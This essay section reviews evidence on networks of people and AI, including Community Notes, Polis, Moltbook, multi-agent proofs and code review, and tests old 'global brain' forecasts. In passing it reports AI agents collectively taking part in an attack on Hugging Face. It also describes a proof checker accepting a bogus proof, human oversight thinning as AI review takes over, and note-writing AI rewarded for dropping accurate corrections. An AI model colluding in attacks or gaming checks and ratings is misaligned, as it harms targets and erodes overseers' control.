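People and AI often do better when they make judgements separately than when they confer. Berger and colleagues note that researchers have reliably found gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, found this for forecasts of real events. GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17 to 28 percent more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

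Averaging works because the two make partly different errors, but the benefit disappears as the AI pulls ahead. When neither forecaster leans consistently high or low, the best weighted average gives the person a positive weight only if

correlation of their errors < AI's typical error / person's typical error

If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the person's forecast stops helping once the AI's typical error is half as large as the person's. So people can still improve the forecasts of a much more accurate AI, but only if they make very different mistakes, for instance because they have information the AI lacks.

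Conversation with AI also makes individual forecasters more accurate. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people an AI assistant to help them answer six forecasting questions. Those with an advanced assistant were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no forecasts. The gain was similar for an assistant deliberately made overconfident. The researchers found no consistent sign that shared advice made the crowd's forecasts too alike and therefore less accurate.

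Creative work is different because variety is part of what people want from it. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with up to five AI ideas about 8 percent more novel than the unassisted ones, and the less creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another.

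Every writer therefore had a reason to use the AI, even though the collection as a whole became less varied. The same could happen worldwide without anyone intending it. If millions of local councils asked the same few models how to prepare for a flood, most plans might improve, but the unusual plan that turns out to be needed might never be written. Doshi and Hauser studied only stories, and users who ask for unusual ideas may get them, so it is still unclear how large this loss would be outside fiction.

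### A machine that looks for common ground

In nearly all of these experiments, the participants shared a goal. The best-known exception is the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator that Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024), each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a political question. The system drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each person would rank them, and picks a winner through a simulated election. The participants criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

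The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, but not when participants only read one another's opinions. The better statements included dissenters' views as well as the majority's.

A 56 percent preference is a modest win, particularly since the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than trained facilitators. But an AI could mediate for millions of groups at once, and no organisation could train enough people to do that. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that researchers have done relatively little empirical work on how well such tools perform. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics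 but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a debate, not replace them.

The Habermas Machine is the most relevant experiment so far for the protection claim, because it involves people who want different things. It also shows how a network could gradually stop consulting them. The system already predicts each person's vote, and if the predictions became accurate enough, an organiser could save time by using them instead of asking people. The statements might be just as good, but the participants would no longer have a say, since nobody could change their mind, object to the question or refuse to agree. Even when a group does agree on a statement, it has no power to carry it out.

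### A society inside one machine

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, ran the experiments behind Evans and colleagues' claim that machine reasoning is social. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and to ordinary chat models. The reasoning models asked and answered their own questions, changed perspective and disagreed with themselves far more often than the chat models, even in texts of similar length, and did so most on hard problems.

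To test whether the conversation helps, the researchers looked inside a smaller model for patterns of activity that go with dialogue. They chose one that represents surprise, as in "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27 to 55 percent.

They also trained a small model on these puzzles. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 percent, and it began to question and contradict itself, even though it was rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. A version first trained on written dialogues learned faster than one first trained on monologues with the same correct answers. After 40 training steps, the dialogue version scored 38 percent and the monologue version 28 percent. The model with no such preparation eventually caught up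 with the dialogue version, so at least in this case, the dialogues seem to have sped up learning more than they raised final accuracy.

"Society" may be too strong a word for these findings. The researchers used an AI model to judge how many voices each text contained and which one was "speaking". On transcripts of real debates with the names removed, it matched words to the right speaker 82 percent of the time for two speakers and 69 percent for four. But text from a single model has no real speakers to check those judgments against. The surprise pattern also made the model check its work more often, which might help even if nothing like a conversation took place. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the gain to a direct effect of the pattern, but in their analysis "direct" includes anything they did not measure separately.

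Even if the finding holds, the disagreement does not have to come from people. Evans and colleagues generalize from conversations inside a model to mixed societies of people and AI, but Kim and colleagues did not compare a model debating itself with one debating a person. A fair test would give the same problems and computing budget to one reasoning model, several different models, and a model with human partners.

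The outcome would probably depend on the problem. Arithmetic puzzles are the easiest case for a model working alone, because it can check its own answers. But all the voices a model simulates come from the same training, so none of them can supply a fact that the training left out. An outside partner could, and it would need to be a person only if the missing fact were something like what people want. Even if a model could guess what people want, simulating a farmer who accepts a new dam would not give it the consent of any real farmer.

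### From short tasks to the long run

Woolley's groups worked together for at most five hours, and Luo's teams for ten days. Longer experiments could give different results, because people change as they rely on AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chat version improved their practice scores by 48 percent, but after the researchers took it away, they scored 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. An experiment that measured only practice scores would have missed this harm, which a version designed to give hints largely avoided.

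Feedback is also scarcer for decisions with long-run consequences. A participant can learn within an hour when to trust an AI's bird identifications. Someone who relies on AI advice about pensions or the climate may wait decades to find out whether it was right, and nobody can learn by trial and error from a decision that ends in extinction.

Short experiments provide little evidence about rare disasters. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Three thousand trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, a network making a million such decisions a day would fail about a thousand times a day.

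Researchers can test groups whose members want different things, though they can't run an experiment for a century. Wu and colleagues ran small-scale negotiations in which a teammate demanded an unfair share and threatened to leave. The leading models reached the best deal for the whole team in only 14 percent of these conflicts, though they could all find it when they worked alone with the full facts.

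## What networks of people and AI already in use show

Three questions matter for each network of people and AI already in use: what people contributed that the machines could not, who could correct or stop the system, and whose interests it served.

### Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to select which ones everybody sees. The programme, Community Notes, began as a pilot in January 2021, when X was called Twitter. It partly resembles Heylighen's global brain, since no editor picks the notes, and X publishes the algorithm and its data.

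If a simple majority decided, the larger political camp would usually win. The algorithm instead looks for notes that people who normally disagree both find helpful, which is known as bridging. In simplified form, it treats each rating (1 for helpful, 0 for unhelpful) as

rating = baseline + quality of the note + (viewpoint of the rater × slant of the note)

The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from the pattern of their past ratings, without asking about their politics. Suppose two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the baseline is 0.5. If 90 raters from the first camp call a note helpful and 10 from the second call it unhelpful, the note has 90 percent support. But a quality of 0 and a slant of 0.5 fit all 100 ratings exactly, because 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 (helpful) and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 (unhelpful), so the note stays hidden. A note that 95 percent of each camp found helpful would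 have a quality of 0.45 and no slant, and would probably appear.

Community Notes seem to work once they appear on a post. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, cite other researchers' studies of it. In one study, researchers judged 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Another found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared, and a third found that the odds of the author deleting the post roughly doubled.

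Most proposed notes never appear, and the rest often appear late. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* cites one study in which X published 8.3 percent of proposed notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. If 80 percent of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, a 46 percent drop in the remainder prevents only about 9 percent of the total (0.46 × 20). A study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026), also found that notes often appear too late to affect a post when it is spreading fastest.

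Bridging also has a built-in weakness, because it doesn't work where the camps disagree. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, the monitoring company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1 percent of the posts it had identified as making false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections. Some of the uncorrected posts came from Elon Musk, who owns X. The method can also be abused by a hostile minority of raters, and The Decoder reports research in which 5 to 20 percent of raters were enough to keep helpful notes they had targeted from appearing.

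### Notes that machines write and people rate

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. By the following September, the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86 percent. The largest AI writer, which X's own team runs, wrote 41 percent of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 percent of the notes shown.

People still point AI writers towards misleading posts and find others that the AI writers miss. Miller and colleagues report that on 30 percent of the posts with a published note, no AI had proposed one. AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have questioned or asked for notes on, and even the longest list left out about 27 percent of the posts where people wrote successful notes.

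Volunteers' more important contribution is rating notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and AI both write notes but only people rate them, and X has kept to that plan. But AI does a good deal of the selecting. X's AI writer discards about four-fifths of its drafts before any volunteer sees them, using models that predict what raters will like. Another model can delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note looks likely to fail. This is sensible, because volunteers' time is scarce, and the AI writer's notes received only 22 percent of all ratings. But it also means that people mostly rate notes that a model has already predicted they will approve.

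In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, published in Agents of Influence, Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, describes building her own AI note writer and finding that an accurate, neutrally worded correction might still fail to win over the raters. Training a system on ratings can therefore reward it for leaving such corrections out.

Raters can block any note, but they can't remove a post, and X can change the algorithm or close the programme whenever it likes. The published code and data let outsiders look for bias, which partly answers Heylighen's complaint about commercial secrecy. Readers benefit most on questions where the camps can agree, and platforms benefit from cheap moderation. In the United States, Meta replaced professional fact-checking with a similar system, which published about 900 notes in its first six months. Over the same period in the European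 Union, Meta used fact-checkers' work to label about 35 million Facebook posts. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since one fact-check can cover many copies of a claim. Still, the necessity claim looks weak in this case, because professional fact-checkers were already doing the job, apparently with much wider coverage.

### Polis and the law in Taiwan

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, applies a similar idea to policy. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's, but they can't reply to them, which makes it hard to quarrel. Software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. One of its measures multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, so a statement with 60 percent support in each of two groups scores higher (0.36) than one with 95 percent in one group and 10 percent in the other (0.095).

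In Taiwan in 2015, volunteers and officials used Polis to consult the public about Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. The consultation was part of a process called vTaiwan. Participants split into supporters and opponents of the company, but both groups backed statements about matters such as insurance and fair rules. Uber, taxi drivers and ministries then discussed the results in a public meeting. In 2016 the government issued rules under which licensed taxis could take bookings through apps and no longer had to be yellow. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after heavy fines and returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental companies.

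By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and its organisers said that more than 80 percent had led to some government action. "Some action" is a loose standard, and many of the issues concerned the digital economy, where officials had few settled positions to defend. The process was only advisory, and Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped start it, complained that it had no power to enforce its conclusions. Its use declined after 2018.

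The people in this network supplied the opinions and the machines sorted them with fairly simple statistics, so the machines could have contributed nothing alone. Ministers and legislators could ignore the outcome. The process served people who had the time and interest to take part, and nobody selected them to be representative. Uber changed its business because the government could fine it, although the consultation probably made the new rules easier to accept.

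### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Within three days it had more than 150,000 registered agents, which appeared to be founding a religion, debating their own consciousness and writing manifestos against humanity. For a few weeks it was the most widely cited evidence that agents could form their own society.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of this came from people. The software behind most agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent should post at regular intervals unless a person intervenes. Telling an agent to post now makes the gaps between its posts less regular. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of about 0.18, while gaps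 of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.44.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 percent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 percent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. None of the six viral stories he traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, probably under common control, wrote about a third of all comments and posted nearly all of them on one day.

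The timing test is weaker than these exact percentages suggest, because agents can post irregularly for technical reasons and people can run scripts on a schedule. Li found no relationship between timing and the other signs of human involvement he examined, such as promotional language. He therefore relies on evidence from a 44-hour shutdown after a security breach, writing that human-run agents returned first because every agent needed someone to log it in again. But elsewhere he contradicts this, explaining a burst of regular posting after the restart by saying that the scheduled agents needed no such help. His broad conclusion is safer because it doesn't rest on timing alone. Security researchers had found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and people could post directly as any agent.

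People probably produced most of the drama on Moltbook. Connecting a very large number of capable agents there did not produce much collective intelligence. Nearly 94 percent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1 percent of the time. The site was useful to promoters, including those selling cryptocurrency, and its owners had so little control over who posted what that the breach did more to stop it than they did.

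### Ten thousand agents and a theorem

Agents with a shared task have done far better. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that they can, with speeds that grow without limit even though the outside force on the fluid is smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. Another AI system then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

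The staff managed the search but wrote no part of the argument. They assigned some groups of agents to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove the opposite. When about 100 agents solved a related problem without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. They also had an AI tool collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

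None of these management decisions seems beyond a machine's ability. OpenAI did not report how one agent would have done with the same amount of computing, so it is also hard to say how much the network mattered. The result resembles "patchwork AGI" in its use of cooperating agents, but each agent ran a model that was already extremely strong at mathematics.

OpenAI decided what the agents worked on and could stop them at any time. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens of text the agents generated on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of those tokens, or about $6.5 million, so few universities could afford to do the same.

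A dispute over credit shows how awkward it can be to ask whose interests such a system serves. OpenAI began work on a maths problem after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether private material from his use of OpenAI's coding tool had played a part in the solution. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. One company can own a network that learns from many people, and those people may get neither credit nor payment.

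### How much direction the agents needed

The start-up Axiom used agents to formalize the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof, by roughly 100 mathematicians, runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to rewrite it as 43.1 million lines of Lean. They resolved 34 noteworthy departures from the published record and consulted experts in the field. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and include the plan that they gave the agents at the start.

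This case for partnership looks weaker beside Anthropic's formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents running its Claude model finished in eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The classification is a much longer proof, spread over hundreds of articles, and may have needed more supervision. But Axiom gave its agents more freedom in a later project. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the agents found many of their own tasks, and that an expert who had first taught them good mathematical taste became less necessary as they picked it up.

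Human mathematicians supplied the original ideas for both of these proofs, but this reliance on past work doesn't show that the agents need people now. Mathematics also doesn't test Heylighen's claim that AI alone cannot gain knowledge of the real world.

People can no longer check some of these results themselves. In November 2026, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help, in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, mathematicians trust the proof because a small, strict program has checked it. However, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in the checker that let Lean accept a tiny bogus proof. The developers have since fixed the bug. Programmers have also written several versions of the checker in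 different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

People still have to check that the computer has proved the right thing. When OpenAI announced progress on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics, five outside physicists checked that the Lean code matched the question. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. This is a promising model of oversight, since a few people can control a result that they couldn't have produced. But it works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want, and nobody can write a line of Lean that means "protect human interests".

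### Research without an answer key

Most research questions have no such checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' work on a six-point scale.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. But their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of the money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later criticized, but the agents added caveats when they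 should have started again.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own answers to compare it with. The agents also used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken. But Kirgis and colleagues found similar failures when they repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem wasn't limited to one company's model. So in mid-2026, people still contributed judgement about which ideas deserved more effort and when an answer was good enough. That may not last, particularly as AI reviewers could already identify much of what was wrong.

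### Review that can't keep up

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and measured how many code changes each submitted. Output had nearly doubled by the tenth month, and by the end AI had written about 90 percent of the changes.

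The number of changes per reviewer also doubled, so a reviewer working the same hours would have half as much time for each one, and the changes had become larger. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and the people who still reviewed changes increasingly approved them without comment.

The proportion of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes. This may mean that the code was fine and the automated review worked well, but engineers can only reverse mistakes they have noticed, and a security flaw may stay hidden for years. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit because it had unlimited access to AI tools and a lot of new code. The system served the target that management had set, but its effect on customers and reviewers is less clear.

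The reviewers kept a formal veto over any change, just as volunteers on X can refuse any note. But a veto depends on somebody having time to read, and human control weakened at this company without any change to its rules.

AI reviewers can make up for some of this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the points that AI reviewers raised and people had missed, 82 percent were correct. But the problem of shared errors also arises here. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two people.

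### Capability and protection

People's contribution to capability is shrinking fastest where a computer can check the answer. In mathematics, AI agents can now solve problems that people had failed to solve for generations, while staff choose the problem and allocate the computing. Open-ended research still needed human judgement in the summer of 2026. Community Notes and Polis are different because their purpose is to find out what people think.

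In all of these cases, protection has depended on a company or government choosing to give people a say. X's volunteers control which notes appear because X made that a rule, and the company could hand the rating to its prediction models at any time. Readers might not notice much difference for a while. Taiwan's participants had influence because officials chose to listen, and the software company's reviewers could block bad code because their employer gave them that right. The more hopeful versions of the protection claim rely on machines being unable to work without people, but that wasn't what kept people safe in any of these cases.

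This counts against the idea that a network protects its members just by including them. It also suggests that people could control systems far more capable than themselves if they keep the right to refuse and have enough time to use it. None of these networks has had to protect anyone's survival, so they are mainly evidence about members' well-being and whether they have a say in decisions.

These networks have also been fairly easy to switch off. Moltbook disappeared for 44 hours when one website went down, and OpenAI's 10,000 agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. For supporters, much of the appeal of a network spanning many companies and countries is that it would have no single owner who could abuse it, but that also means no one company or country could shut it down.

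## How forecasts of a global brain have fared

Theorists of the global brain in the 1990s did not expect a handful of companies to own so much of it. Their forecasts are worth checking because the claim that a global brain will protect humanity is also a forecast, and its supporters still rely on the same assumptions: that the web will organise itself, that control will stay spread out, that connecting people makes them cooperate, and that people will remain the main source of the network's intelligence.

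### A thinking internet by 2019

In *Wild Computing*, Goertzel (1999) predicted that the internet would become a "largely autonomous, globally distributed intelligent system" over "the next decade or two" and would merge with human thinking into a global brain. He wrote the book between March 1997 and March 1999, so the forecast period ended in 2019 at the latest.

Goertzel imagined one AI system spread across the internal networks of tens of thousands of organisations, learning from the questions people asked and the work they did. No such system existed in 2019. The internet had plenty of AI by then, but in separate products from rival companies, mostly built for narrow tasks such as ranking search results.

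Goertzel also had a commercial interest in his forecast. He was chairman of Intelligenesis, which collapsed in 2001, and he thought its Webmind software could start the process. He took some encouragement from an email group on the global brain, whose members had nearly all reached the same conclusions. But the group admitted only people who had published on the idea, and few people publish on an idea they don't take seriously.

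More than twenty years before ChatGPT, Goertzel expected a machine to survey the web pages people had written, find subtle patterns in them and use the patterns to create new content. This is a fair description of a large language model. But he expected the thinking to happen across the web itself, whereas companies copied much of the web into their own data centres and trained models there.

### From bus routes to the economy

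Forecasts about particular tools have done better. In *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, Heylighen (2002) started from a journey planner that the Brussels transport company had put online in 2001. He expected later versions to follow travellers by satellite, correct them when they took a wrong turn, and charge them automatically. Phones can now do all of this. He also expected drivers to sell spare seats through software, which some now do, and buses to change their routes to suit waiting passengers, which most still don't.

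Heylighen then extended the idea to the whole economy, predicting that better matching of buyers and sellers would raise growth and reduce inflation and instability. Better matching did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008 or the high inflation of 2021 and 2022, though the internet was not the main cause of either. A journey planner works well because the traveller tells it where to go, and nobody can do that for an economy. Even in his transport example, Heylighen relied on governments to tax polluting routes.

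He said openly that he was writing a utopia, which he thought should above all offer "a simple and appealing picture". It would be unfair to judge every sentence as a prediction, but the later forecasts were bolder and came with less of this kind of warning.

### The return to Eden

In *Return to Eden?*, Heylighen (2013) argued from current trends and evolutionary mechanisms that a distributed superhuman intelligence would gain four almost divine abilities "within the next few decades". He defined each ability in practical terms, and HuffPost (2014) summarised how he expected them to arise.

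| Promise | Practical meaning | Expected means | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Knowing everything needed to solve people's problems | Semantic web, AI, online courses | AI answers far more questions than in 2013, but many problems remain unsolved |
| Omnipresence | Being available anywhere at any time | Connected devices, wearable computers, cloud computing | Most people are online, but around two billion are not |
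| Omnipotence | Providing any product or service at negligible cost | Robots, nano-assemblers, 3D printing | True of some digital services, but not of food or housing |
| Omnibenevolence | Aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number | Education, abundance, connection | Little sign of it |

Heylighen's "a few decades" from 2013 could run into the 2040s, so his forecast could still come true. Omniscience has come furthest, though not quite by the expected route of the semantic web, a project to label online data so that machines could interpret it. Language models made much of that labelling unnecessary by learning from ordinary text.

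HuffPost also predicted a personal assistant that would guide people towards their goals. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) describes a similar assistant, Meta's personal agent Muse, which noticed that its user's airline credit was about to expire and, when asked, requested an extension from the airline.

Heylighen's warnings have proved more accurate than his optimistic predictions. He expected failures to cascade through a highly connected world, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted flights around the world. He also expected "psychological parasites" to make people lose touch with reality, and chatbots that encourage users' delusions fit that description. He thought a passive way of life would make people lose some of their abilities, and the students who did worse at mathematics after losing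 access to GPT-4 are a small example. Heylighen hoped that a "global immune system" would prevent the worst of these problems, but no such system protects the internet as a whole.

### Whether connection made people cooperate

HuffPost acknowledged that omnibenevolence was "the hardest to justify with mechanisms". The case for it was mostly an extrapolation from the observation that people seem to become less violent as they grow richer, better educated and more familiar with other cultures. On this reasoning, war, dictatorship and corruption should end in a world where everyone is wealthy, well educated and familiar with other cultures.

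Heylighen's later abstract, *The Global Brain*, did suggest a mechanism. People and devices strengthen the connections that benefit them and drop the rest, which he said leads to "ever lower conflict and friction". But a connection can benefit both people who use it and harm someone else. For example, a fraudster and a dealer in stolen phone numbers both have good reason to strengthen theirs.

Billions of people have come online since the 1990s, but the promised peace has not followed. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though millions of people had relatives across the border and could message them. Goertzel's book also quotes a more specific prediction by Gottfried Mayer-Kress. He predicted that in a world with a global brain, China would recognise it was better off without mass car ownership, but China has since become the world's largest car market.

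Supporters can fairly reply to Mayer-Kress's critics that the global brain has not arrived yet. But that reply means that connection alone isn't enough, so supporters have to say what else is needed.

According to the Harvard Gazette, Glen Weyl thinks social media has worsened polarisation in Western countries by favouring divisive voices, while censorship in China makes it hard for online communities to form around shared knowledge. He sees Polis, the consultation tool used in Taiwan, as a kind of vaccine against polarisation. If he is right, networks encourage cooperation when people design them to, so the designers' motives are very important.

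Cooperation inside a network can also harm everyone outside it. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026) reports that in the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves into teams and called themselves a "collective", and some made sacrifices for the group. Their cooperation was impressive, but it was not the omnibenevolence that Heylighen envisaged.

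### Peters and the missing owners

In his PESA Agora editorial, Michael Peters found the idea of a global brain attractive but called it "an incomplete account" because it left out political economy, meaning who owns the system and who gains from it. He borrowed the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's division of a communication system into content, code and infrastructure. Content can be free while a few companies control the code and infrastructure.

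Peters mainly had undersea cables in mind. He cited a 2019 estimate that the number of cables partly owned by Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had grown eightfold in five years. These companies already used more than half of all international bandwidth. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also had nearly 65 percent of the cloud data storage market. Such companies could charge smaller rivals more to use the cables, although consumers might pay lower prices for a while.

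Peters said he wanted to supplement the theory rather than criticise it, but his point weakens it. Because the network's "thinking" is spread over billions of parts, Heylighen had inferred that nobody would control it. But a company can own the machinery that all those parts depend on without doing any of the thinking.

Lessig's three layers also fit AI. The content is humanity's collective writing, much of it free to read. Some companies let anyone download the code and weights of their models, which spreads control. But the infrastructure is extremely expensive. *From AGI to ASI* includes an estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, a nearly 10,000-fold increase (2.5¹⁰). Few organisations can keep up, so a small number of companies train the strongest models and decide who may use them. Most of the personal agents that One Useful Thing mentions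 come from companies of this size, including Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google.

The assumption that control would stay spread out has therefore held up badly. Goertzel saw the danger in the 1990s, when he wrote that the most profitable "Web mind" might not be the sanest. But he treated this as a possible obstacle to good engineering, although the real question was who would pay the engineers. He later proposed an "AI Nanny" to watch over humanity, which would concentrate control even further.

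The assumption that the web would organise itself has proved somewhat more accurate. Volunteers built Wikipedia without a central plan. Search and recommendation systems learn from what people click, much as Heylighen and Bollen proposed, though each company keeps the results to itself. AI agents can now divide up work without instructions, and One Useful Thing's author admits wrongly expecting people to design agent teams as carefully as they design companies.

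AI agents can organise themselves, but only after a company has put a lot of effort into teaching them how. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called this kind of behaviour "very difficult" to train.

### Whether people would be left behind

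In 2013 an article on the news site The Conversation used Heylighen's idea to answer fears that advanced AI would make humanity extinct. Its main argument was that AI should be compared with the collective intelligence of all people and their tools, rather than with one person's brain. This global brain is far harder to overtake and keeps improving, which makes it "much less plausible that humanity will be left behind".

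The comparison is flawed because the article counts AI among humanity's tools, so every advance in AI also makes the global brain more intelligent. AI could never overtake a global brain defined this way, even if people contributed almost nothing to it, but AI could still leave those people behind.

The article also gave a practical reason for optimism. It argued that machines would need human interpreters for a long time, because people understand the world through their senses and movements, which the robots at that year's RoboCup football tournament imitated poorly. It added that there was "no real economic incentive" to replace people at what they do well.

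The economic part of this was plainly wrong. Employers mostly pay people for tasks that people do well, so automating those tasks can save the most money. According to *From AGI to ASI*, many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build AGI within a decade. The argument about the senses has lasted longer, since people still do most of the world's physical work. But models without bodies have learned to interpret a surprising amount of the world from text and pictures.

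People supplied most of what these models know, and *From AGI to ASI* raises the possibility that this leaves them dependent on human concepts and poor at forming new ones from raw data. But the human share is shrinking. Over the past year, later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks, have begun to use at least as much computing as the first stage, which uses human writing. Good human text may also run out before 2030, which gives developers another reason to use simulations and model-generated material. Simply training models on their own output can make them worse, so it isn't certain how far developers can reduce their reliance on human text.

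### Four routes to superintelligence

Current forecasts give networks an important role but people a smaller one. In a November 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute, Genewein described four routes from AGI to superintelligence, several of which could happen at once. *From AGI to ASI*, which he wrote with thirteen colleagues, covers these routes at greater length.

One route to superintelligence is to keep scaling up models, data and computing. Genewein and his colleagues estimate the tenfold yearly growth by multiplying the gains from better chips (1.5), higher spending (2.5) and better algorithms (3), then rounding down from 11.25. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of a given task to fall by a factor of four each year. A task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $1,000 in ten years, since 4¹⁰ is roughly a million. Millions of fast copies of a model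 might together form a superintelligence even if no single copy were cleverer than a person.

Another route is a new technical approach, such as one that needs far less data or energy. This is the hardest to forecast, because nobody can extrapolate from an invention that doesn't exist yet.

Recursive self-improvement could lead to explosive growth or soon stall. It could work through better designs, through useful data that one generation of models produces for the next, or through a division of labour that frees resources for more specialists. Researchers have no historical precedent for estimating its speed.

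Better coordination among agents is the route closest to a global brain. Agents might trade in an unplanned market, or a central planner might direct them. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly and would need fewer layers of managers. But *Что будет после AGI* notes that coordination gets harder as groups grow, and that errors, manipulation and collusion can spread among agents.

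Expectations have changed considerably since 1993, when the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge also gave four routes to superhuman intelligence in *Technological Singularity*: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human mind. Three of the four included people. Genewein's routes are all ways of improving AI, and in the coordination route the members of the network are AGI agents. *From AGI to ASI* discusses mixed groups of people and AI, but mainly as an open problem, because the AI members could think and communicate much faster than the people.

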